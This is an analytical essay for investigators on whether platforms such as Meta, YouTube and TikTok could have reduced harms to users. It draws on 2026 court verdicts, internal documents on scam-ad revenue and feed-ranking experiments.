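In a consumer protection case, the New Mexico jury found on March 24 that Meta had made false or misleading statements about child safety and engaged in "unconscionable" trade practices, the broadcaster DW reported. KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026) reports that the jury imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 on each of two counts for 37,500 young users, a total of $375 million. The judge had told jurors to count people under 18 who used the platform because they were not properly informed of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had been. A company could break this law by hiding a danger even if no engineer knew how to remove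 it. Meta said it disagreed with the verdict and would appeal.

A day later, a Los Angeles jury decided a claim by one woman, identified only as Kaley, who had used social media compulsively since early childhood. Huamani and Ortutay, in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*, report that jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent in the "design or operation" of their platforms and each company's negligence a substantial factor in causing harm. Jurors also found that the companies had failed to warn of dangers. They split ten to two on every question, according to Good Morning America. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70 percent. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction'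 Verdict* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in June. Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026).

Negligence means a failure to take reasonable care, so this verdict implies that the companies could have done something better. They might have redesigned the feed, displayed a warning or kept small children off the service. The jury did not have to choose among these or estimate how much any of them would have helped.

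The New Mexico judge, Bryan Biedscheid, came closest to addressing what Meta was able to do, because he had to decide what to order it to do. On August 6, he ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares. He ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund to repair the damage and to change how it treats young users for five years. He found that Meta could easily establish the age of most users near 18, who leave traces such as driver's licenses and purchases. For users near 13, he called the task "far more difficult". This supports a claim that Meta was unable to identify them, though part of the obstacle is legal, since a federal privacy law limits the data that Meta may collect from children to train an age-prediction model.

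Biedscheid ordered no changes to Meta's algorithms because he considered the state's requests vague, thought they would interfere unreasonably with Meta's business, and believed they would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. His decision was not a finding that Meta was unable to change its algorithms. Meta said it would appeal this ruling too, according to Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M*.

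A larger case ended without a verdict. In late August, during the second week of a federal trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years to settle claims by 51 states and territories, and another $5 billion if other large platforms adopt comparable protections, the Washington Examiner reported in *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*. Meta denied the allegations and said the agreement did not admit liability, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). A company may settle because it expects to lose or because a trial is expensive and unpredictable, so the settlement does not establish what Meta knew or could have done.

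TikTok settled several cases before trial, including the first school district's lawsuit (The Next Web, *Snap, YouTube, and TikTok settle school addiction lawsuit*) and the second Los Angeles test case (Stan, 2026, *TikTok settles second addiction case*). In August it was finalizing agreements in three more (Claims Journal, 2026, *TikTok Finalizing Trio of Settlements in Addiction Litigation*). It lost in Texas, where Judge Cory Liu ruled without a jury that the company had intentionally misled the public about its safety standards (Stan, 2026, *A Texas judge has found TikTok liable for misleading parents*). That ruling concerns what TikTok told people and does not establish whether TikTok could have met the standards it advertised.

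### Who chose the documents

The people who release internal documents usually want to prove something. Haugen accused Facebook of putting profit before safety, and state attorneys general quote whatever helps them win. A plaintiff's lawyer who finds one rejected fix and ten adopted ones has good reason to quote the rejected one. Even an extensive release has gaps. The technology site Gizmodo published a set of Facebook's papers on ranking and described them as "unfiltered, if fragmented".

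Companies also select what to disclose. They ask courts to seal business secrets, and they may withhold confidential exchanges with their lawyers under attorney-client privilege. The judge in the Oakland case raised concerns about how Meta was handling that privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. If executives discussed a risky decision mainly with lawyers, the record may contain the warning and the outcome but not the reason for the decision.

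An investigator can correct for some of this by tracing what came before and after a single decision. Anyone who quoted only Stepanov's memo would miss that Facebook had already adopted the same kind of fix for civic and health content. The investigator should also ask for the records that ordinary work would have produced, such as experiment results, launch reviews, budgets and replies to the original message. These records can help distinguish a fix that managers rejected after staff tested it from one that staff tested and found useless. A quotation from the initial proposal would look the same in both cases.

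The rank of the people who wrote and read a document also matters, because large companies employ thousands of people who write proposals, and most proposals fail. The April 2019 memo on deep reshares shows that one data scientist thought limiting them would help, but not that the limit would have worked or that anyone with authority read the memo. The later tests of downstream MSI are much stronger evidence, because staff changed the ranking and measured what happened.

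### Judging what owners say they can do

Companies describe their abilities differently to different audiences. In court, a company gains by saying that a harm is hard to prevent, because people seldom blame anyone for failing to do the impossible. It gains by claiming control when it addresses parents, who want to know that their children are safe, or advertisers, who don't want their products next to abuse. (Meta's internal documents on scam advertising, which come up later, add a case where the advertisers themselves caused the harm.)

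After the New Mexico verdict, Meta said that it worked hard to keep people safe and was clear about the challenges of identifying and removing bad actors. The jury had just found that its earlier statements about child safety were false or misleading. Biedscheid noticed a similar mismatch within the trial. Meta spent considerable time on how teenagers get around its age checks and other safety tools, then expressed what he called "exasperated surprise" that they misused its AI chatbots. If a company knows that users evade one safeguard, it has reason to expect that they will evade others.

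A plea of inability made in court should hardly change an investigator's mind, because companies that could have stopped the harm would often say the same thing. As an invented example, suppose that 90 percent of companies that truly could not stop a harm would plead inability when sued, and that 70 percent of those that could have stopped it would do the same. An investigator who starts at even odds should raise the probability of real inability only to 56 percent after hearing the plea. Suppose instead that the investigator finds a message an engineer sent to a colleague before any lawsuit, saying that the team had tried everything and failed. If such messages turn up in 40 percent of cases of real inability but only 5 percent of the others, this one should raise the probability from even odds to 89 percent.

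Published statistics require the same caution. Meta regularly reports how common rule-breaking content is, but Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness for New Mexico, testified that these reports reflect Meta's ability to detect problems rather than how common the problems are. A low figure could mean either that the platform has few problems or that Meta is poor at detecting them.

Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more trust. Many of Biedscheid's orders came from Meta's own proposals, including most of the measures on compulsive use. Meta had an obvious motive to offer less than it could do, so its offers are good evidence that it believed it could do at least that much, but they don't show the most it could do. Meta also offered to try to build, within two years, a model that identifies users under 13, but a promise to try is weaker evidence of ability than a promise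 to do it.

Zuckerberg's reported answer to Stepanov is useful for similar reasons. He was speaking privately, not in court, to someone who knew the system well, and he objected that the fix might reduce engagement. He had little to gain by exaggerating Facebook's ability to make the change. However, he may have overestimated the loss of engagement, and Hagey and Horwitz give no figure for it.

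## Estimating what a fix would have cost

Platforms usually run randomized experiments to estimate how much a fix like Anna Stepanov's would reduce engagement. An investigator should ask for the company's own experiments and, where those are missing, turn to experiments by outside researchers.

### What a randomized test measures

Suppose a platform wants to know what would happen if it demoted hateful posts. It randomly assigns 200,000 users to either the current feed or a new one that demotes those posts. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be nearly alike in age, politics and habits, so any sizable difference that appears later is probably due to the new feed. After a month, users of the current feed see 10 hateful posts and spend 40 minutes on the platform each day, while users of the new feed see 6 and spend 39 minutes. The new feed has reduced exposure to hateful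 posts by 40 percent and time on the platform by 2.5 percent.

Dividing the first percentage by the second gives the harm removed per unit of use lost:

E = [(h₀ − h₁) / h₀] ÷ [(u₀ − u₁) / u₀]

Here h is the amount of harmful content that users see, u is their use of the platform, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the current and new feeds. In the example, E is 16, so the platform removes 16 percent of the hateful posts for each percent of use it gives up.

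This ratio is useful for comparing fixes, but it can't show that a fix was good enough. A change that removed 2 percent of the hateful posts and 0.1 percent of the use would score 20 and leave almost all the harm in place. The investigator also has to check that the reduction meets the standard set in advance, and that the lost use, converted into money, falls within the cost limit. The experiment doesn't measure engineers' salaries or political trouble, so the investigator has to estimate them separately.

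### Facebook's "bad for the world" tests

In 2020, Facebook ran experiments of this kind on the model mentioned earlier, which spotted posts that users considered "bad for the world". *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes them, drawing on an internal summary. In the surveys behind the model, users were more likely to rate a post as bad if it had reached many people. The first version demoted such posts strongly, which worked but reduced sessions, Facebook's term for visits, which its executives watch closely. According to the summary, the results were "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions".

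The team next tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. More objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but neither sessions nor time spent fell, and Facebook approved this version. The results circulated inside the company in November 2020, so the tests took place before the early 2021 date Narayanan gives.

The summary is unusually direct evidence that a fix worked and that the drop in use counted against it. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, replied that the company never changes the News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent. That may be true in general, but the team's summary gives the fall in sessions as its reason for trying something else. Roose and colleagues do not report how large the fall was, and the classification depends on it. If sessions fell by 0.2 percent, Facebook probably tolerated the posts that only the stronger version would have demoted, but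 a fall of 20 percent may have been more than any reasonable limit would require Facebook to accept.

A version between the two might also have been better than either. Suppose, with invented figures, that the weak version cut "bad for the world" posts by 10 percent without reducing sessions, a medium version cut them by 25 percent and reduced sessions by 0.3 percent, and the strong version cut them by 40 percent and reduced sessions by 2 percent. Each increase in strength removes another 15 percent of the original posts, but going from medium to strong loses 1.7 percent of sessions, compared with 0.3 percent for going from weak to medium. An owner could reasonably reject the strong version for losing too many sessions and still have no good reason to reject the medium one. An investigator should therefore ask which strengths the company tested, and be wary if it tested only an extreme version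 before giving up.

### Turning the ranking off

Critics often propose a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested one on consenting Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US election, in cooperation with Meta. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a summary of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, reports that time spent fell by an average of 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram over the three months of the test.

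The chronological feed was also a poor remedy for misinformation. The share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by 70 percent on Facebook and 20 percent on Instagram. Users saw more political content on both platforms, although Facebook users saw less content that was uncivil or contained slurs. The researchers detected no effect on users' political attitudes or polarization.

Results from Twitter were similar. The company had kept some users on a chronological feed since 2016. Cunningham and colleagues report that these users saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day than other users, and that the rate of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8 percent higher. One likely reason is that platforms build quality filters into their ranking systems, so switching off the ranking can remove those filters along with the preference for posts that attract clicks.

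Meta and X have both changed their ranking systems since these results were collected. For the period they cover, the results count against the claim that Facebook could easily have reduced misinformation by going back to a chronological feed. But they would not support an owner's claim that every fix was expensive, because turning off ranking is one of the crudest changes an owner can make.

### Demoting particular posts

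A narrower fix may cost less because users don't especially want some of the posts it removes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked 806 Twitter users about the top ten posts in their ranked timelines and the ten most recent posts from accounts they followed. The ranked posts expressed more anger and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents. Users also said they wanted the political posts in the ranked timeline somewhat less than those in the chronological one. However, people may spend time on posts they dislike, so removing them could still have reduced use of Twitter.

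In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tried moving such posts down the feed. In the summer of 2024, their browser extension intercepted participants' X feeds, and a language model scored every political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for political violence. In one of two parallel experiments, with 727 people, the extension moved posts with at least four of these features down the feed for half of the participants. Over a week, those participants saw 91 percent fewer of these posts than the control group did, and their feelings toward the opposing party warmed by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

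The effect of a fix on use of the platform is less certain. The 2024 preprint reported no statistically significant change in visits, time spent or likes. But The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that, in the version later published in *Science*, people with the cleaner feeds spent less time on X and gave out fewer likes. A result that is not statistically significant could easily be due to chance, but it does not show that the effect is zero. Losses much smaller than a study of 727 people can detect still matter to a large platform.

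Small losses also make the ratio E unstable. In the preprint, the control group averaged 1.53 visits a day and the treated group 1.49, a fall of 2.6 percent, which would give an E of about 35. If the true fall were 0.5 percent, E would be about 180, and if it were 8 percent, E would be about 11. Reporting only the 35 would make a very uncertain estimate look precise.

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer cost. The researchers recruited 742 people and used a browser extension to hide toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group for six weeks. Text counted as toxic if it was rude or disrespectful enough that a software classifier predicted at least three in ten readers would object. The extension hid about 7 percent of posts, comments and replies, which cut the average toxicity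 of the text this group saw by 73 percent across the three platforms. The group spent 9.2 percent less time on Facebook and saw fewer ads.

| Experiment | Fix | Change in harmful content seen | Change in use | Harm removed per 1 percent of use lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | Hide toxic text, Facebook | −73% | −9.2% time spent | 7.9% |
| Same | Same | −73% | −27% ads seen | 2.7% |
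| Same | Hide toxic text, Twitter | −73% | −6% ads seen | 12% |
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological feed, Facebook | +70% (untrustworthy sources) | −20% time spent | None, since the harm rose |
| Same | Chronological feed, Instagram | +20% (untrustworthy sources) | −10% time spent | None, since the harm rose |

The first two rows describe the same people on the same platform, but E is almost three times as high when use is measured by time. Facebook makes its money from ads, so the second row is probably closer to what the fix would have cost it. If revenue fell in proportion to ads seen, the 27 percent loss would exceed all three limits considered for the hypothetical video company, while Twitter's 6 percent would fall within the 15 percent limit. The ratios are rough because the harm figure is an average for all three platforms. The researchers hid everything above one threshold, and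 hiding only the worst posts would probably have cost less.

In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that those who saw more toxic posts were 18 percent more likely to open the comments. Yet people rated a hateful post as less entertaining than a similar harmless one, and there was some evidence that they wanted more money to read posts like it. An owner who hides hateful posts may therefore lose use that its users did not much value, but it would still lose the revenue, which is the relevant cost for judging what it could afford.

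### Field experiments published in 2026

Two newer experiments suggest that some fixes would cost little. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative ranking systems on 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers. The experiment lasted six months around the 2024 US election. One system promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, another also demoted insults and outrage, and a third added news from reputable outlets. The other two replaced some political posts, one with posts that challenged party stereotypes and the other with posts that both Republicans and Democrats would probably value.

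Taken together, the five systems narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. E has no sensible value for X because it divides by lost use, and X lost none. Stray and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume every platform has already reached the point where benefiting society further must mean losing business.

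This doesn't show that X could have reduced polarization without giving anything up, because the polarization result pools all three platforms and users reported slightly worse experiences overall. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* also acknowledges that the reason use rose on X and fell elsewhere is unknown.

The other experiment took place on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 people to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the same election. The engagement-based feed showed roughly 37 percent more outrage and political content than the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80 percent more after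 it. A third feed, which limited the reach of very frequent posters and toxic posts, exposed users to less toxic content than the engagement-based feed did. Its users also enjoyed Bluesky more after the election. But greater enjoyment may not mean higher revenue, and Bluesky's users lean left, so the result is only modest evidence of what the same feed would cost Meta.

### Costs that fade and costs that grow

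Platforms typically run an experiment for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch a change, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Some losses outlast the experiment but later disappear. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and exceeded that of a comparison group. Facebook saw the reverse pattern when it gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality rules. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4 percent more posts than others, but after two years they were less active.

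Other losses grow. In a 2018 Facebook test of a partly chronological feed, time spent was down 3 percent after ten days and still falling when the test ended. An investigator therefore can't assume that a loss in a short trial was either temporary or permanent. The workshop's examples of fading losses are encouraging, but platform staff may find it easier to talk about quality rules that succeeded than about ones that failed.

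The investigator should record both the long-run cost of a fix and the cost the owner expected. If YouTube had stopped its test after three weeks and shelved the change, it would have overestimated the cost. The videos would still count as tolerated, since YouTube knew about them and could have demoted them at little cost. But the decision would be weaker evidence that YouTube put profit first, because its managers would have been mistaken about which choice was more profitable.

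### What small trials miss

A fix may work differently once everyone has it. Publishers have little reason to change their posts when a platform tests a new feed on 1 percent of their audience, but a strong reason when the whole audience gets it. Stray and colleagues expect this to increase the benefits of their ranking systems, because politicians and journalists would write more constructively to gain reach. There is some evidence of a similar effect among ordinary users. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic text from users, those users' own posts and comments became 30 percent less toxic on Facebook and 25 percent less toxic on Twitter. In a full launch, their friends would have seen those milder posts.

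The costs could also grow. If every Facebook user spent 9 percent less time there, people would probably write fewer posts and comments, leaving their friends with less to read. A small trial wouldn't measure this effect because participants' friends outside the trial keep posting as usual.

People may also exploit a fix once they learn how it works. Facebook had an algorithm that demoted "hate bait", meaning posts that attract hateful comments without breaking the rules, but used it in groups and not on pages. Two people told Roose and colleagues that the policy team had limited it because it would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, a Facebook executive, disputed this and said attackers could have gotten a page demoted by flooding it with toxic comments. His worry is plausible, and a short test that nobody outside the company knew about would not have shown whether attackers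 would do this.

A fix can also replace one harm with another. Milli and colleagues simulated a timeline that ranked posts by whether users said they wanted to see them. It contained less political hostility, but almost all of the reduction was in hostility toward the reader's own side. Readers saw fewer posts from their political opponents and about as many attacks on them as before. Measuring only total hostility would not have revealed this problem. When the researchers used hostility to break ties between equally wanted posts, the timeline became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided. They had only about twenty posts per user to rearrange, so a platform with thousands might do better.

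Timing also affects what a fix can achieve. In the experiment on X described earlier, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that people who started using the algorithmic feed followed more conservative activists. People tend to keep following such accounts after switching the algorithm off, which helps explain why switching it off did not reverse its effects. A test that turns off a long-running feature therefore estimates what the owner could have achieved by acting late, and may greatly underestimate what it could have prevented by acting early.

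Finally, the fix must have been possible at the time. Piccardi's and Stray's teams used language models that Facebook did not have in 2018, so their results are weak evidence about what it could have done then. But the toxicity classifier that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used performed slightly worse than the winner of a public competition held in 2018. Facebook could probably have built something comparable that year, although it would still have had to accept the drop in use.

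## Checking what happened when incentives changed

Investigators often have no experiment to rely on, because the company never tested the right fix or never released the results. A new law, lawsuit or advertiser boycott can provide some evidence instead. It changes how much money the owner makes or loses from a harm but leaves its engineers and software the same, so if the harm falls soon afterward, the owner could probably have reduced it earlier.

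### What a fall can tell an investigator

This reasoning assumes that owners respond to money. Let C be the yearly cost of a fix, including lost revenue, F the yearly penalty for leaving the harm alone, and p the chance that the owner will have to pay it. An owner who has the means to fix the harm, and cares only about profit, will do so when

pF > C

Suppose a company ignored a harm while the expected penalty, pF, was $5 million a year, then fixed it when a new law raised that to $80 million. The fix probably cost between $5 million and $80 million a year. If the investigator set the limit on bearable cost at $100 million, the company could have afforded the fix all along. If the limit was $20 million, the investigator still can't tell whether the company could have afforded it.

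The investigator needs to know when the owner learned of the penalty as well as when it began, because an owner may act when legislators announce a law, months before it takes effect. If the harm was already falling before the owner learned of the penalty, something else was probably reducing it. The method the owner used to reduce the harm must also have existed earlier, because a company that adopts a detection tool a month after its invention may be responding to the invention rather than the law.

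Comparing the market with a similar one that has no new law helps to rule out wider trends. If A is the amount of harm in the market with the law, B is the amount in the comparison market, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark before and after, the estimated effect is

(A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

Suppose users in one country saw 100,000 scam ads a day before a law and 70,000 after it, while users in a neighboring country went from 100,000 to 110,000. Subtracting the neighbor's change from the first country's gives a reduction of 40,000. That is right if scam ads would have grown by 10,000 in both countries without the law. But the law may have driven those 10,000 ads from the first country into the neighboring one. In that case it removed 30,000 ads from the first country, and the two countries together saw only 20,000 fewer. The totals are the same either way, so the investigator has to track individual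 advertisers across the border to find out which happened.

### What Meta earned from scam ads

Meta's scam advertising is an unusually good case for this test because governments raised the penalty in some places and not others, and Meta's staff recorded how the company responded. Reuters obtained internal Meta documents and published a series about them in late 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints several of the articles.

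In late 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1 percent of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. It estimated that users saw 15 billion ads a day with clear signs of fraud, and that these ads brought in about $7 billion a year. Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, called the 10.1 percent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true number was lower. The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads 'might' have accounted for* (2026) reports that Rima Amin, a security policy manager at Meta, later told a London conference that "real scams" might have made up 3 to 4 percent of revenue. She said the larger figure included suspicious ads and some legitimate businesses whose ads scammers had copied. Even 3 percent of Meta's 2024 revenue is $4.9 billion, so by either estimate Meta knew that it had a large problem.

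Meta's staff also compared the likely penalties with the revenue. In a November 2024 document, they put revenue from scam ads with higher legal risk at $3.5 billion every six months, almost certainly more than "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". In another document, they anticipated fines of up to $1 billion. According to the November document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy.

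According to the documents, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers in the first half of 2025 also could not take actions costing Meta more than 0.15 percent of total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. If scams made up 3 percent of revenue, they brought in $2.7 billion, and the team could have removed only about 5 percent of that before reaching the limit. Legitimate ads blocked by mistake also counted toward the limit, so the team could have removed even less. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta also planned to cut the share of revenue from scams and other banned ads to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025, which would be hard to do under such a limit unless other advertisers replaced most of the lost income. But if the team did work under the limit, its failure to stop most scams in those months is almost no evidence about whether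 Meta could have stopped them, because Meta wasn't seriously trying.

Meta had other ways to limit scam ads besides the budget. It banned advertisers only when its software was at least 95 percent certain of fraud, and charged likely scammers below that threshold more for their ads. Stone said that tests of the higher prices showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. A lower threshold would have stopped more scams but also banned more honest businesses.

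### Advertiser verification in Taiwan

Regulators have mostly asked Meta for advertiser verification, which requires advertisers to prove their identity before their ads run. Without it, a banned fraudster can return with a new email address. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, carried the Reuters article on how Meta responded.

Meta had been verifying political advertisers since 2018 by requiring identity documents and a confirmed US address, and Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all advertisers. According to Meta's documents, it could have introduced universal verification in any country in less than six weeks.

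In 2023, Taiwan passed a law requiring platforms to verify people who advertised financial products. Meta asked for more time and then, according to the documents, failed to satisfy the regulators. In 2024, the regulators demanded verification of all advertisers and threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's total profits in Taiwan, and Meta rushed to verify advertisers before the deadlines. Taiwan's broader anti-fraud act took effect on July 31, 2024 (Ministry of Digital Affairs, 2024). Meta moved slowly under the first, weaker threat and quickly under the second, in the same market and with the same technology, which is hard to explain if the obstacle was technical.

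The threatened fines were so enormous that an outsider could infer from Meta's compliance only that verification cost less than leaving Taiwan. A closer estimate has to use Meta's own figures. The company put the cost of verifying advertisers worldwide at about $2 billion, and staff thought that blocking unverified advertisers could eventually cost up to another 4.8 percent of revenue. With 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, the total could reach $9.9 billion, or 6 percent of revenue, if both losses fell in the same year. That is between the 5 and 15 percent limits considered for the hypothetical video company. If the $2 billion were a one-time expense, later years would cost at most 4.8 percent, just inside the 5 percent limit. Some of the lost revenue would have come from scams, but it still counts toward what Meta could afford.

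The benefit is more doubtful than the cost. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately cut scam ads by up to 29 percent in places that required it, including Taiwan and Singapore. Taiwan's digital ministry told Reuters that stricter regulation had cut the rate of investment scam ads by 96 percent and of identity impersonation by 94 percent. Both figures could be accurate, because Meta measured the immediate effect of one tool, while the ministry measured a year of changes in particular kinds of scam. Taiwan had also built an AI system to scan Meta's ads and a website where citizens could report fraud.

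Verification alone would therefore not have met a standard that required Meta to halve its scam ads. This partly supports Stone's reply that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best with more powerful tools, but it doesn't explain why Meta went without a tool that could remove more than a quarter of the scams in a market. Policy staff had planned to announce universal verification in the first half of 2025, but the company postponed the announcement and then canceled it, for reasons that don't appear in the documents.

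### Where the blocked ads went

Many fraudulent advertisers target several countries at once. When Meta blocked their ads in Taiwan, its delivery system showed them more often elsewhere. "Revenue was redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries," according to a March 2025 document, whose author added that the harm would move as well. Carrier Management gives no figure for how much moved, so readers can't project the reduction in Taiwan onto the rest of the world. Comparing Taiwan with a neighboring country would also overstate Taiwan's improvement, because rerouted ads would raise the neighbor's total.

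Meta owned the platform both in the countries the scams left and in those they moved to, so this displacement isn't a sign that it couldn't control them, though displacement sometimes is. Staff concluded that verification had to be "enforced globally" to reduce scams instead of relocating them, but Meta continued to extend it country by country. In October 2025, Meta announced in *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Select Advertisers Delivering Ads to Thailand* (Hyde-Carter, 2025) that some higher-risk advertisers would have to verify themselves to comply with Thai guidelines.

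Scams are harder to follow once they leave the advertising system. In December 2025, the technology site mashdigi relayed a warning from Meta that Taiwan's scammers were turning to private messages and impersonating people's acquaintances, which verifying advertisers can't stop. Even so, mashdigi's *Meta removed 780 million fraudulent ads in Taiwan!* reports police figures showing that fake-investment cases and the money lost to them had both fallen by more than 70 percent since August 2024. (The headline is a mistranslation, and the article gives 7.8 million ads.) If the police figures are right, scammers did not simply move the whole business into messages, at least for investment fraud. But the figures don't show how much of the fall was due to verification rather than Taiwan's other measures.

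### A crackdown that Meta reversed

A campaign against scams from China is stronger evidence of what Meta could control, although no government ordered it. Chinese companies can't sell to users at home through Facebook, but they can advertise to people abroad, and they spent $18.4 billion on Meta's platforms in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19 percent of its revenue from China came from ads for scams, gambling, pornography and other banned content. It set up a specialist team, whose enforcement reduced the share to 9 percent in the second half of the year.

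Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese ad agencies. A document from late 2024 attributes the pause in the team's work to a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck". By mid-2025, the banned share was back up to about 16 percent. In a separate exchange that May, a staff member asked whether Meta would punish the large agencies behind a surge in banned ads, and a colleague said no because "the revenue impact is too high".

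Cutting the share from 19 to 9 percent more than halves it. Ten percent of $18.4 billion is about $1.8 billion a year, or 1.1 percent of Meta's total revenue. The true loss would have been smaller if honest advertisers had bought some of the vacant space, though the team's wages would add to the cost. The crackdown therefore exceeded a 1 percent limit only slightly, if at all, and was well within a 5 percent one. That makes the return of Chinese scams in 2025 a much clearer example of tolerated harm than Meta's refusal to verify advertisers worldwide.

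Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary, that Mark Zuckerberg did not order its closure, and that Zuckerberg's instruction was to redouble efforts against scams everywhere. Reuters could not establish exactly what Zuckerberg had said. His precise role affects how much he is to blame, but not whether Meta could have kept the team. A better objection is that scammers might have found ways around the team if it had lasted, which a few months of success can't rule out. However, Meta dropped the effort while it was still working, and one document indicates that it also shelved other measures that had done well in tests.

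### Checking the company's own figures

Companies under pressure have a reason to improve whatever measure their critics use. In 2024, Meta learned that Japanese regulators were judging its performance by searching its Ad Library, a public database of ads. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find scams, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. Soon they went four days without finding any. Japan did not impose the verification rules Meta had feared, and Meta added the method to a "general global playbook" for dealing with regulators.

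Stone called it disingenuous to suggest that this was misleading, because staff removed the ads from Meta's platforms as well as from the library. Those removals did reduce scams. But if a company cleans up the searches that regulators make, those searches no longer show how common scams are elsewhere on the platform. An investigator should instead sample ads at random or use search terms that the company can't predict.

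Counts of deleted ads are also hard to interpret. According to mashdigi, Meta removed 7.8 million scam ads in Taiwan between March 2024 and December 2025, or roughly 370,000 a month. A later release from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs puts the total at 10.9 million by mid-July 2026, which implies more than 400,000 a month since December. Meta may have become better at catching scams, or scammers may have submitted more of them. Neither source reports how many scam ads Meta missed, which would help decide between these explanations.

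Stone also cites a 58 percent fall in users' reports of scam ads worldwide over 18 months. Reports could fall even if scam ads didn't, because users may stop reporting when nothing happens. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of valid reports about scammers who messaged users.

Outside figures are less favorable to Meta. The banking association UK Finance attributes 61 percent of Britain's authorized push payment scams, in which victims are tricked into sending money themselves, to Meta's platforms, according to The Next Web (2026). In the United States, reported losses to scams that began on social media rose from $0.26 billion in 2020 to $2.1 billion in 2025, according to Xcelcor's *What did the EU find about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram?* (2026). Both figures also include scams that began in messages or marketplace listings,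 so they could rise even if scam ads declined.

Meta has expanded verification since Reuters published the documents. The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads amid accusations* reports that the company wants verified advertisers to supply 90 percent of its ad revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70 percent. Meta says the rest would come from low-risk businesses such as "local ice cream shops". The expansion is more evidence that Meta could have verified more advertisers earlier. It doesn't yet show whether verification reduces scams, since a fraudster with forged or borrowed documents may pass an identity check.

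### YouTube's borderline videos

Other platforms' responses to pressure are harder to interpret. In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those claiming that the earth is flat. In December, it reported that Americans were spending 70 percent less time watching recommended videos of these kinds from channels they didn't subscribe to.

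The basic method was old. Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at YouTube, wrote in 2021 that the company had built a classifier in 2011 to keep racy and violent videos out of recommendations. YouTube would still have needed new training data to detect conspiracy theories, which are harder to recognize than nudity, but nothing suggests that it had to wait for a scientific advance.

Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) checked the result from outside the company in *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos*. They collected the videos that YouTube suggested to a logged-out viewer after clips from more than a thousand popular channels, and identified conspiracy videos with their own classifier. Recommendations of these videos fell by about 70 percent by the spring of 2019, then rose again to about 40 percent below their level at the time of the announcement.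 The improvement was real, but an investigator who relied on the best months would overestimate how much of it lasted.

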